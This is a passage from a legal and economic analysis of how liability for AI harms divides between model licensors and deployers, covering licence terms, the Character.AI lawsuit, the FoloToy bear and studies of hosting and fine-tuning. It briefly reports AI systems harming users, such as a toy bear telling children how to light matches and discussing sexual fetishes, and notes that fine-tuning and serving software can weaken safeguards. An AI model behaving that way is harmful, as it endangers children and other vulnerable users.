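*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the rule on an AI model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on language models. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took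 a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

Google strongly disagreed, saying it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a component.

The ruling is useful to victims, but one trial judge made it at a stage when the court had to assume the allegations were true. It also depended on an unusually close relationship between the companies. A licensor that delivers its weights under a standard contract does much less than Google allegedly did, so a victim would usually have to prove that the model itself was defective. Even if a court found both companies liable, each might not owe the full sum, because many states, including Florida, have largely replaced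 joint and several liability with a rule that each defendant pays only its own share.

### Deep pockets and the cost of recourse

States that made this change were responding to an old complaint that joint liability leads victims to pursue whoever has the most money. Suppose a court awards 1 million in damages and assigns 90% of the blame to the health-software firm and 10% to the licensor. If the firm is bankrupt, the licensor has to pay the full 1 million, even though its share is 100,000. Google is far richer than Character Technologies, so a plaintiff would have good reason to want Google in the case.

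German industry made a broader version of this complaint about the Directive. The BDI, the country's main industry federation, argues in its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) that the reform upsets a balanced system at industry's expense and invites abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. The Bundesrat, Germany's chamber of states, singled out component makers when it commented on the costs in its opinion, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

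The Directive limits the problem by making a component maker liable only if its component was defective. A rich licensor with sound weights should owe nothing, although the presumptions may force it to spend money proving that the weights were sound. If the weights were defective, someone still has to absorb the bankrupt firm's 900,000. If each company paid only its own share, that loss would fall on the patient. The licensor is better placed than the patient to guard against it, because it can check a customer's insurance before signing the licence.

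The more serious objection is the cost of recourse. A second lawsuit has to settle which layer failed, the question that joint liability spared the victim, and experts may have to compare the original weights with the fine-tuned ones. If that lawsuit costs each side 100,000, it may be worth fighting over 700,000 but not over 20,000, so for small claims the company that the victim happens to sue will bear the loss. That will often be the company whose name is on the product. A small firm could therefore end up paying for many minor injuries caused by a flaw in a large licensor's model.

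The firm may also have trouble getting the licensor's evidence. Article 5 lets someone who has legally taken over a victim's claim bring it under the Directive, which might give a firm that has paid the patient the patient's disclosure rights and presumptions. But national courts may be reluctant to apply rules meant for injured people to a dispute between two companies.

Supporters can reply that the companies can agree on how to divide the cost before an accident happens. The licensor and the firm already have a contract, and a clause that fixes their shares would cost far less than a lawsuit.

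## The case for leaving the division to licence contracts

A licensor and its customer already have a contract, which can set out who tests the model, who warns the users, who may switch the service off and who pays if something still goes wrong. Supporters of this approach would have the law protect the victim and let the companies arrange everything else, because the companies know their own deal better than a legislature does.

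Suppose a filter that catches dangerous dosing answers would cost the licensor 60,000 to build into its model, or a licensee 20,000 to build into its own product. If the health-software firm is the only customer that needs the filter, the firm should build it. If four customers need it, the licensor should build it, because they would spend 80,000 building it separately. Under a statute, the job has to be assigned to one company in advance, whereas companies negotiating a contract can give it to whichever of them can do it for less. They can also adjust the licence fee to reflect the risk. A phone maker that blocks all questions about medicines, for example, might accept a licence with no promises about doses and pay less for it.

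Contracts also change faster than laws. The EU has still not settled who answers when an agent changes its own purpose. Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what the company's new Dots agents do on their behalf. But the speed mostly helps the company that writes the terms. The argument for contracts works only if customers can judge the risks they accept and refuse terms they dislike.

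### How software came to be sold "as is"

Today's terms follow a pattern much older than AI. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, a merchant implicitly promises that its goods are fit for ordinary use. The merchant can cancel that promise with words such as "as is" and limit what the buyer recovers if the goods fail. When companies began selling programs separately from computers, around 1970, they adopted both the disclaimer and the limit. In the 1980s the makers of mass-market software printed these terms on the package or put them inside.

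A software company cannot test its program on every machine and for every task, and one bug can cause losses at thousands of customers in the same month. If the company had to cover all of those losses, a cheap program could bankrupt it. A developer that licenses an AI model to many companies faces the same risk.

American courts mostly enforce these limits between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, decided by the Supreme Court of Washington State in 2000, a building contractor had bid $1.95 million too low for work on a hospital because of a bug in Timberline's program. Timberline already knew of the bug, which appeared only under unusual conditions, and had sent a newer version to some of the customers who had run into it. The licence limited damages to the price paid for it, and the court enforced the limit, although the contractor had never negotiated it. The usual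 justification is that a business can read the terms, buy insurance or choose another supplier. But the contractor could hardly have insured itself sensibly against a bug that Timberline had not disclosed to it, and the health-software firm would have the same problem if the licensor kept quiet about the wrong dose.

Courts do refuse to enforce some limits on liability. The Code treats a limit on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods as presumptively unfair, but not a limit on damages for commercial losses. In California, whose law governs many of the model companies' contracts, a company cannot contract out of responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. The state's supreme court held in 2025 that this also rules out a cap on damages for wilful injury. Neither rule is likely to help the health-software firm, because the money it pays the patient for a bodily injury is itself a commercial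 loss, and nobody in the running example meant any harm.

### What three model companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's standard services agreement (May 2025 version) and Google Cloud's general terms (2025). All three are public terms for customers who use the licensor's service. When a licence hands over a closed model's weights, the companies usually negotiate its terms and keep them secret.

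| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside claims the licensor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outside claims the customer covers | Its inputs and data, forbidden uses | Its applications and content, uses that break the agreement | Its applications and data, forbidden uses |
| Cap on other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event, or $5,000 for free services |
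| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud |
| Who must check the answers | Customer | Customer | Not stated in the general terms |
| What users must be told | Not to rely on factual answers without checking them | No general warning required | No general warning required |
| When the licensor can suspend access | Suspected breach, security risk, legal bar, or a material rise in its costs | Breach, legal requirement or security emergency | Policy breach not corrected within 24 hours; immediately for security, legal reasons or certain breaches |

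Anthropic and Google Cloud can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas.

None of the three companies promises to cover a customer whose product injures someone. OpenAI promises that its service will broadly match its documentation, but that is not a promise that an answer is correct.

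Copyright indemnities are the best evidence that contracts can divide risk sensibly. Only the licensor knows what it trained the model on, and Google Cloud says it covers claims over both the training data and the generated output. The customer decides how to use the output, so OpenAI withdraws its cover if the customer switched off the relevant filters or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights. Each company therefore has a reason to take the precautions within its control.

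A licensor could offer the same bargain for injuries, for example by covering dosing errors as long as the customer leaves a medical filter on. None of these standard terms does so, perhaps because licensors fear that one flaw would bring many large claims at once, or because customers have not insisted. The absence of such a promise from a standard contract doesn't show that it would cost more than it is worth.

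Instead, the companies limit medical use. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It nevertheless sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, whose users must verify its information and exercise their own professional judgement. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which apply to developers who use Gemini outside Google Cloud, go further and forbid clinical use, medical advice and any use that needs a medical device regulator's approval. They also make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and ban apps that people under 18 are likely to use. The health-software firm could not build its dosing product on that service without breaking the contract.

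Google's ban assigns risk clearly, and a developer that reads it can license another model. But a ban protects patients only if the licensor enforces it. Otherwise the licensor may collect fees from companies that make medical products and still cite the ban as a defence against claims over those products.

### What a cap does to the licensee

Suppose the health-software firm pays 200,000 a year under a licence that caps the licensor's liability at twelve months' fees. A court orders the firm to pay the patient 1 million, and the fault lay entirely in the weights. Without the cap, the firm could recover the full 1 million from the licensor, but with it the firm recovers 200,000 and bears the remaining 800,000, or four years' fees.

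The cap also makes the division of blame mostly irrelevant. If a court assigns the firm 30% of the blame, its share is 300,000, but it still bears 800,000. The division changes what the firm recovers only if the licensor's share is below 20%. If the flaw injures a second patient in the same year, the firm owes 2 million and still recovers no more than 200,000. A firm that signed its contract three months ago has paid only 50,000, so it can recover even less when it knows the model least.

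The firm might not recover even the capped amount. All three companies exclude indirect or consequential losses, and a licensor could argue that these include damages a customer pays to someone else. However, OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the agreement", so a customer could argue that it doesn't limit a right of recourse under product liability law. That argument is harder to make against Anthropic, whose cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability.

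The outcome changes again if the patient sues the licensor. OpenAI's and Google Cloud's customers must cover third-party claims related to their own applications, and the cap does not limit that promise. Read literally, the promise could make the firm repay everything the licensor owes for a flaw in the licensor's own weights. The table shows what each company pays if the weights alone caused the harm and a court enforces the terms as written.

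| Patient collects from | Relevant licence term | Firm bears | Licensor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | None | 0 | 1 million |
| Firm | Licensor's liability capped at 12 months' fees | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Licensor | None | 0 | 1 million |
| Licensor | Firm covers all claims about its application | 1 million | 0 |

American courts often read such indemnities narrowly when the company seeking cover was itself careless, so the last row shows the worst case for the firm. Google Cloud's indemnity also doesn't apply to the extent that Google's own breach of the agreement caused the claim. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims related to their inputs, their data and forbidden uses, but not everything their applications do. But the clinic's question to the model is an input, and Anthropic could argue that a claim over the answer is related to it.

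Defenders of caps can reply that the firm may prefer a cheap licence. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100 a year, the uncovered 800,000 costs the firm 8,000 a year on average. A licensor that cannot see how the firm uses the model might charge much more than 8,000 to take over the risk. This is a good reply when both companies know the odds. But the firm needs the licensor's test results to estimate them, and these standard terms give it no right to see those results.

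### Buyers with and without bargaining power

OpenAI accepted different terms for the US government. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement with no customer indemnity. The liability cap does not apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI can suspend the whole service only if the law requires it or there is a security emergency, so an ordinary breach of its policies is not enough. Disputes go through the government's own procedure instead of private arbitration.

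Bargaining power is only part of the explanation, because federal law generally forbids agencies to promise open-ended indemnities. But the agreement shows that OpenAI can sell its services without a cap on liability for injury caused by negligence. If the health-software firm had the same clause and could prove that the licensor was negligent, the 200,000 limit would no longer apply to its claim.

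A small company accepts the standard agreement by clicking a button. It gains little by switching suppliers, because all three offer almost the same cap and indemnity. *AI and accountability* (2025), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls companies that build on other companies' models the "squeezed middle", because the model's provider may not give them the protection their own customers demand. If a hospital group insists that the health-software firm cover all injuries, the firm must either lose the sale or promise the group 1 million with only 200,000 of protection from the provider, and bear any shortfall itself.

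A standard contract may give risks to whoever is least able to object, which weakens the claim that contracts give them to whoever handles them most cheaply. The licensee could still be the right company to check its own product, but it did not take on that job, or the cost of the licensor's mistakes, through negotiation.

### Licences for published weights

Companies that publish weights promise even less. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that supplies the model "as is", leaves users to decide whether it suits their purpose, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages. Meta doesn't indemnify users, but they must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. Meta's use policy also forbids them to hide known dangers of their systems from end users. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require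 the user to delete the weights, but it has no technical means of deleting them itself.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in open-source software. The modified licence disclaims all warranties and liability, and requires no indemnity from users. It does not require them to test the model or warn anyone, and it has no termination clause. Moonshot's one addition requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. If a company downloads the model for a medical product and a patient sues both companies, it therefore gets no contractual protection from Moonshot and owes Moonshot nothing under the licence.

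Meta's conditions are stricter, but they have to reach the people who eventually use the model. Llama's licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the terms. Such requirements often fail in practice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers had removed restrictive clauses by releasing their work under a more permissive licence. The study compares declared licences, so it does not measure how often anyone used a model in a forbidden way. It does suggest that many companies never see the original developer's conditions. Those companies may not have agreed to cover that developer's losses either, since a contract normally binds only those who accept it.

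### The FoloToy case

A licensor that keeps its weights can enforce its terms without going to court. In November 2025 the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI said it had suspended the developer for violating its policies, and FoloToy took the toy off the market.

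OpenAI acted within days, far faster than a court or a regulator could have. Its standard agreement lets children use its services with a parent's consent, so it did not forbid FoloToy's toy, Kumma, from the start, whereas Google's Gemini API terms would have. But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had tested the toy, even though the conversations passed through its servers. Kumma was back on sale within about two weeks, after what FoloToy described as a safety review, and the press reported that its settings offered newer OpenAI models.

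Suspension also treats the misbehaviour as the customer's fault. That was mostly fair to FoloToy, which had put a general-purpose model into a bear for small children, apparently without adequate filters. It would be unfair in the running example, where the flaw is in the model's weights. If the licensor cut off the health-software firm, the clinics would stop getting wrong doses from that product, but the flaw would remain and the phone maker's users would still be at risk. The licensor would also be judging a dispute in which it had an interest, because blaming the customer would draw attention away from its own model. And if the firm ran its own copy instead of using the licensor's servers, the licensor could end the licence but could not switch off the model.

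### Victims and the limits the law sets

The patient and the phone user never signed the licence, so its cap does not reduce what they can claim. They also cannot enforce its promises. Google Cloud's terms state that they give no benefits to third parties. If one of Anthropic's customers fails to warn its users that answers may be false, a misled user cannot sue for breach of Anthropic's terms, although a court might treat the missing warning as evidence of carelessness. Victims may not even learn that a licence exists. OpenAI's agreement forbids either company to speak publicly about their relationship without the other's written permission.

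The phone user may have accepted the phone maker's own terms, which could also cap liability. That cap would fail in the EU, because Article 15 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive prevents a contract from limiting or excluding a company's liability under the Directive towards an injured person.

Article 15 does not protect one company from another, so the phone maker may have to pay 1 million and still face a cap on what it can recover from the licensor. The German government's view is that any companies may agree to waive recourse. A licensee could argue that the Directive's special rule on such waivers for small software suppliers would be almost pointless if large licensors could demand them too. The government's view seems more likely to prevail because recourse is a matter of national law, though courts in other countries may disagree.

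Under Section 201 of the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could not include a clause in its contract with a deployer that waives rights, bars a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by the product. Any such clause would be unenforceable. This might include the mandatory arbitration clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, since arbitration keeps disputes out of court. A judge would have to decide whether a twelve-month cap is unreasonable. A cap of 200,000 on a risk of 1 million looks low, but the same cap might be reasonable for a customer that uses the model to write advertisements.

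The bill would leave licensors another way to shift liability. It makes deployers liable for intentional misuse, so a licensor could ban medical use in its terms and argue that the health-software firm misused the model. Section 201 would probably not apply to that ban, because the ban on its face limits what the customer may do, not what the licensor owes. A court could still ask whether the licensor knew about the medical product and kept charging for it.

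## Whether a harm comes from the shared model or from one deployment

The licensor should bear more of the cost if most harm comes from flaws in the model's weights, and deployers should bear more if most harm comes from how they set up and use their copies. Researchers have measured how much copies of one model differ, but their tests use exam questions and computer tasks rather than real accidents, so the results only partly resolve the dispute.

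### The same weights on different hosts

A company that runs a model makes many choices the licensor may never see. It may compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits to save memory and money. It picks the software that runs the model, limits the length of answers and decides how much randomness to allow. It may also add hidden instructions or a filter that blocks some answers.

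The settings a company chooses for its deployment can matter as much as the model's weights. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 93.18% on a mathematics test when it could write up to 1,024 tokens per answer. With a limit of eight tokens, it scored 0.08%, because almost every answer broke off before the solution. A company would soon notice such an extreme limit, but a milder one could cut off the warning at the end of an answer about a drug.

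In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether commercial hosts ran open models as released. They sent the same prompts to 31 services from nine companies and used a statistical test to compare the answers with those from the original weights, which Meta had published for four Llama models. Eleven services failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and some services' answers differed more from the original model's than a different model's answers would have. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that could affect the answers. The results date from summer 2024. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, though the company learned of the research only when it was public.

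A host's answers can differ from those of the model's developer without being worse. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. All six differed measurably on 12 short prompts, but the size of the difference did little to predict how well a host did on hard science questions. Long tasks may be more sensitive to differences between hosts. DigitalOcean, the host with the most erratic answers, completed 82.6% of the computer tasks that required the least work from the model and 13.6% of those that required the most. Longer tasks are harder on any host, though, so this drop does not prove that DigitalOcean was at fault.

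Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models themselves so that they didn't have to guess what commercial hosts were doing. They tested the models on five serving programs and a reference program, with the same weights, prompts and hardware each time. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program but only 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models. Two hidden defaults in Ollama explained much of the gap. One added an extra marker at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. The other penalised the model for repeating itself, which makes step-by-step reasoning harder, and removing that penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. The choice of program also changed how vulnerable the same model was to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, by up to 8.9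 points.

Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults, because programs round numbers differently and one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. These effects did not consistently help or hurt. A court could reasonably blame a host for failing to check a default, but hardly for a rounding difference that nobody could have predicted.

Most copies seem to behave much alike, with a few large failures that better settings could prevent. On the mathematics problems, three of the five models in Pape's study varied by less than half a point between programs. *SiliconBench* (2026) found six of eight programs within about 1.5 points of the reference for one small model, and all five programs tested on two newer models within 1.4 points. Ollama was again an exception, scoring 0.45 against the reference's 0.74 when the prompt included five worked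 examples.

A model can also behave differently in the licensor's own service than it does when a customer runs the weights alone. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to models from several developers and found that their refusal rates differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. Anthropic's models stood out, which the study attributes more to Anthropic's service than to the weights. If so, a customer that receives only the weights may not get the same protection, and testing the licensor's service could make the weights look safer than they are.

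### Moonshot's checks on hosts of its Kimi models

Moonshot AI has tried to distinguish faults in its Kimi models from faults in other companies' setups. After users complained of odd test scores, it traced a significant share of the cases to wrong settings, such as the amount of randomness. It then tested other companies that host Kimi and found widespread differences from its own service, according to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it tests.

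The company now offers six checks. A host must first show that it enforces the right settings. The other five cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, solving long mathematics problems, calling outside tools and writing software. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which a commercial host can easily afford.

The tool check replays Moonshot's prompts on another host and compares the responses with those of the official service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. In November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. All the calls were correctly formatted, but Fireworks made 13% fewer. In a medical product, a missing call could mean that the model guessed a dose instead of using the calculator.

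A setup can also fail outright. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program. The official service had made no formatting errors in 4,000 requests, but the first results on vLLM were "broken".

These checks compare a host with the licensor, so they cannot find a flaw that both have. If Moonshot's own service gave a wrong dose, a host that gave the same wrong dose would pass. *Token Arena* (2026) has the same limit. It calls a service faithful if it scores at least 99.5 out of 100 for similarity to the developer's own service, and modified if it scores below 95. In the running example, the phone maker could injure its user even with a perfect score.

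### Failures that copies share

The average scores of two copies don't show how many questions both fail. That overlap matters more to a court, because an error that recurs in several products suggests a fault in the shared weights. Overlap figures for finished products are hard to find, partly because companies don't disclose their failures, but the results from Pape and colleagues can be used to calculate the overlap for two copies of the small DeepSeek model.

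The reference copy got 284 of the 1,319 mathematics problems wrong, and the Ollama copy got 503 wrong, which is 219 more. The two copies gave different answers to 361 problems. Suppose Ollama solved *c* of the problems that the reference copy had failed. It must then have failed 219 + *c* problems that the reference copy had solved. Each of these counts as a different answer, so:

*c* + (219 + *c*) ≤ 361, and therefore *c* ≤ 71

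That leaves at least 213 problems that both copies failed, or 75% of the reference copy's failures. These shared failures make up between 42% and 56% of those on Ollama, the worse copy, even though this pair has the largest gap in the study.

The overlap does not prove that the weights were flawed, since other models would fail on the hardest problems too. Two finished products with different instructions and different users would probably share fewer failures than two bare copies of the model. Still, the figures make it harder to put all the blame on either the licensor or the deployer.

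### How fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

The health-software firm changed the model's weights as well as choosing its settings. Williams and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the company doing it doesn't intend to. A court would also want to know how often ordinary commercial fine-tuning has this effect, and it couldn't learn that from a general warning.

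Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 samples of computer code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the samples, their test detected a change in the model's answers more than half the time. The test did not measure whether the answers were dangerous, but the result suggests that the firm should also test questions outside the medical ones it trained on.

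Some changes are much harder to detect. Many companies use a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that after 256 training steps this method changed a small model's weights about 250 times less than full fine-tuning did. The change was hard to detect with any of the tests they tried. A general check of the firm's model might therefore miss fine-tuning that had changed the answer to one rare question.

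Fine-tuned products also inherit features of the original model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, found that when an original model met certain fairness standards, the models fine-tuned from it faced a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They compare an AI product to a blended soup, because nobody can separate what each company contributed by examining the finished model. Investigators therefore also need the original model's weights.

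### How to trace a fault

Suppose investigators want to know why the patient in the running example got a wrong dose. They can change one part of the product at a time:

1. Obtain the log of the conversation, including the clinic's exact question, the firm's hidden instructions, any documents the product added, the settings and the model version.
2. Repeat the request in the firm's product to see whether the wrong dose comes back.
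3. Run it on the fine-tuned weights without the firm's instructions.
4. Run it on the licensor's unmodified weights.
5. Run it on the copies held by the phone maker and the cloud host.

| Where the wrong dose appears | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Unmodified weights and every other copy | The shared weights |
| Only copies with the firm's fine-tuning | The fine-tuning |
| Only the complete product | The firm's instructions, documents or settings |
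| Unmodified weights on one host only | That host's software or settings |
| Rarely on the unmodified weights, often in the product | Both the weights and the firm's changes |

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend keeping the base version of a model so that someone can check whether it produces the same harmful output. If the base model behaves well in standard tests, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation. That would be too generous to the licensor here. A standard test might never include the rare phrasing, so the investigators have to use the patient's actual question.

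They also have to ask it many times, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If the unmodified model gives the wrong dose in 0.8% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 45% chance of showing no error (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). They would need about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can replay the original exchange more closely if the log records the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that use the same seed from those that only compare the general pattern of answers.

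Outsiders can do only part of this work. Wu and colleagues point out that a service's answers alone cannot show which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. To find out, investigators need the host's software and settings and the firm's fine-tuned weights, so they depend on the companies under suspicion.

### Why a failure rate is not a share of blame

Suppose the investigators also put 1,000 dosing questions to the unmodified model and to the firm's product. The unmodified model gets 8 wrong (0.8%) and the product gets 60 wrong (6%). The product has 52 more failures than the unmodified model:

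(6 − 0.8) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.87

So about 87% of the product's failures are beyond what the bare model would produce. The licensor might ask the court to make the firm pay for 87% of the patient's loss, or 870,000 of the 1 million.

But the figure describes a group of failures, and the patient suffered only one. In the running example, the wrong dose comes from the weights and appears in every copy, while the 52 additional failures may concern different questions. The firm's product could therefore be worse than the original overall even if the firm did nothing to cause this error.

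Even for the whole group, 87% is a minimum. If the product repeats all 8 of the bare model's errors, the firm's changes account for the other 52 of its 60 errors. If the fine-tuning corrected those 8 and introduced 60 new ones, the changes account for all 60. To find out how many errors are new, the investigators would have to compare the two lists of errors question by question.

The figure also depends on which host's software runs the bare model. If the same weights fail on 2% of the questions on another host, the excess falls to 67%, so each side would argue for the host that helped its case.

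The largest difficulty is that causing a failure is not the same as being to blame for it. If the original weights were so fragile that even careful fine-tuning made them unreliable, and the licensor knew this but kept quiet, the firm's changes would have caused most of the failures, but the licensor would deserve much of the blame. Counting failures also gives a harmless error the same weight as one that causes a fatal overdose.

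Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, explains that courts divide responsibility by a rule, not by calculating a precise probability for each company. They traditionally ask how much a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm. Each stage of building an AI product affects the later ones, so a court cannot treat the stages as independent causes and multiply their probabilities. If it cannot separate the contributions, it can hold the companies jointly liable. Hilbert cites compensation for radiation exposure, which pays a claim once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. Under such a rule, an 87% probability would lead to full payment.

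The 87% would still be useful evidence that the firm had made the product much less reliable, and the firm would have to explain why it sold the product anyway.

### Who holds the logs and old versions

No single company is likely to have everything the investigators need, and the patient has almost none of it.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Clinic or health-software firm, sometimes the host | Deleted or never stored |
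| Instructions and fine-tuned weights | Health-software firm | Replaced by an update |
| Unmodified weights | Licensor and companies with a copy | Licensor has retired the model |
| Serving software and settings | Whoever runs the copy | Changed without notice |
| Results from other copies | Phone maker, cloud host and its customers | These companies are not part of the lawsuit |

Some laws let a court presume a defect when a company withholds such evidence, but the other licensees cannot learn from a presumption what to fix. Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That should cover the clinic's dosing product but probably not the phone assistant. If the assistant runs on a system like Apple's, which is designed not to store conversations, there will be no log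 to examine.

A log that gives only the model's name may not identify what ran. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new software. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and two others, xAI and Fireworks, did not reply.

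Hosts could keep better evidence at little cost. Under a scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, which commits it to one version without revealing the weights. It also stores about one kilobyte of data per token, so that an auditor can later check whether that model produced a given answer. A 1,000-token answer would need about a megabyte. The provider could delete the data after a set period if nobody asked for an audit, but a patient might not discover an injury until after the data had been deleted.

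Retired models are a harder problem because outsiders can no longer test a closed model once its licensor withdraws it. A newer version may not have the flaw, so it is a poor substitute. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. With open weights, anyone can keep a copy. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers kept using older open models after newer versions came out, so people may still be using a version long after its developer has moved on to a newer one.

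Old weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model's answers, because the software that ran them can change the answers. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the serving program and its version, the exact model file, the numerical precision, the hardware, the settings and how the program formats prompts. For a commercial service, where much of this is hidden, they recommend recording the provider, the model identifier, the date and any system fingerprint the service supplies.

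### Records that would settle the question

Incident records with these details would let researchers test the licensors' and deployers' competing claims. They could rerun the requests that led to several hundred confirmed injuries, drawn from different products, on the unmodified weights and on at least two other licensees' copies. If 80% of the errors recurred on the unmodified weights, the case for holding the licensor responsible would be much stronger. If only 10% did, most of the responsibility would probably belong with the companies that adapted and deployed the model.

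The sample would have to include small hosts as well as large ones, and the researchers would need to know how many requests each host handled. Otherwise, a popular host could look dangerous only because more people used it. Each record would also have to name both the model version and the host, so that researchers don't mistake a bad default setting at one host for a flaw in the weights.

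## How each liability rule changes what companies spend on safety

Even if investigators could trace every wrong answer to one company, making that company pay would prevent future accidents only if it changed what the company does. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied how liability affects the precautions companies take. Their theory is fairly clear when only one company can prevent an accident, but much less clear when a licensor and several licensees can each help prevent it.

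### How much care is worth its cost

The usual aim is to keep the combined cost of precautions and accidents as low as possible. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this total as *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is the spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. Suppose the health-software firm risks causing a loss of 1 million:

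| Spending on tests | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | 4% | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 50,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 80,000 |

The firm should spend 20,000, because the next 30,000 would prevent only 10,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability it has a reason to do so, since it pays for both the tests and the accidents. A negligence rule has the same effect if the courts consider 20,000 of testing reasonable care, because a firm that spends that much owes nothing for the accidents that remain. But the price of its product then leaves out 40,000 of expected harm, so people will use the product more than they should. The court also has to know how much testing is reasonable, which is hard with a technology this new.

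When both parties can reduce the risk of an accident, both need a reason to do so. Shavell notes that a common summary of the theory, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, assumes either party could prevent it entirely alone. In Shavell's model of an injurer and a victim, a victim who always receives full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. Neither does a licensee whose licensor pays for every accident.

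### One correction and five licensees

With a shared model, one company's precaution can protect the customers of many others. Suppose the licensor can spend 3 million to correct the wrong dose, preventing 1 million of harm at each of five licensees. The correction is worth making because it prevents 5 million of harm in all. Each licensee can also spend 100,000 to add a check to its own product, preventing 400,000 of harm from its own instructions and settings. Without any of these precautions, the harm totals 7 million.

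The table shows what each company would do if it looked only at its own costs. It assumes the licence fees are already fixed, and it leaves out the licensor's own chat app, which would give the licensor some reason to correct the model under any rule.

| Rule | Licensor's correction | Licensees' checks | Precautions plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor pays for all harm | Made | Not made | 5 million |
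| Deployer pays for all harm | Not made | Made | 5.5 million |
| Joint liability, licensor ends up paying 70% | Made | Made | 3.5 million |
| Joint liability, licensor ends up paying 50% | Not made | Made | 5.5 million |
| Deployer pays, and licensees fund the correction together | Made | Made | 3.5 million |

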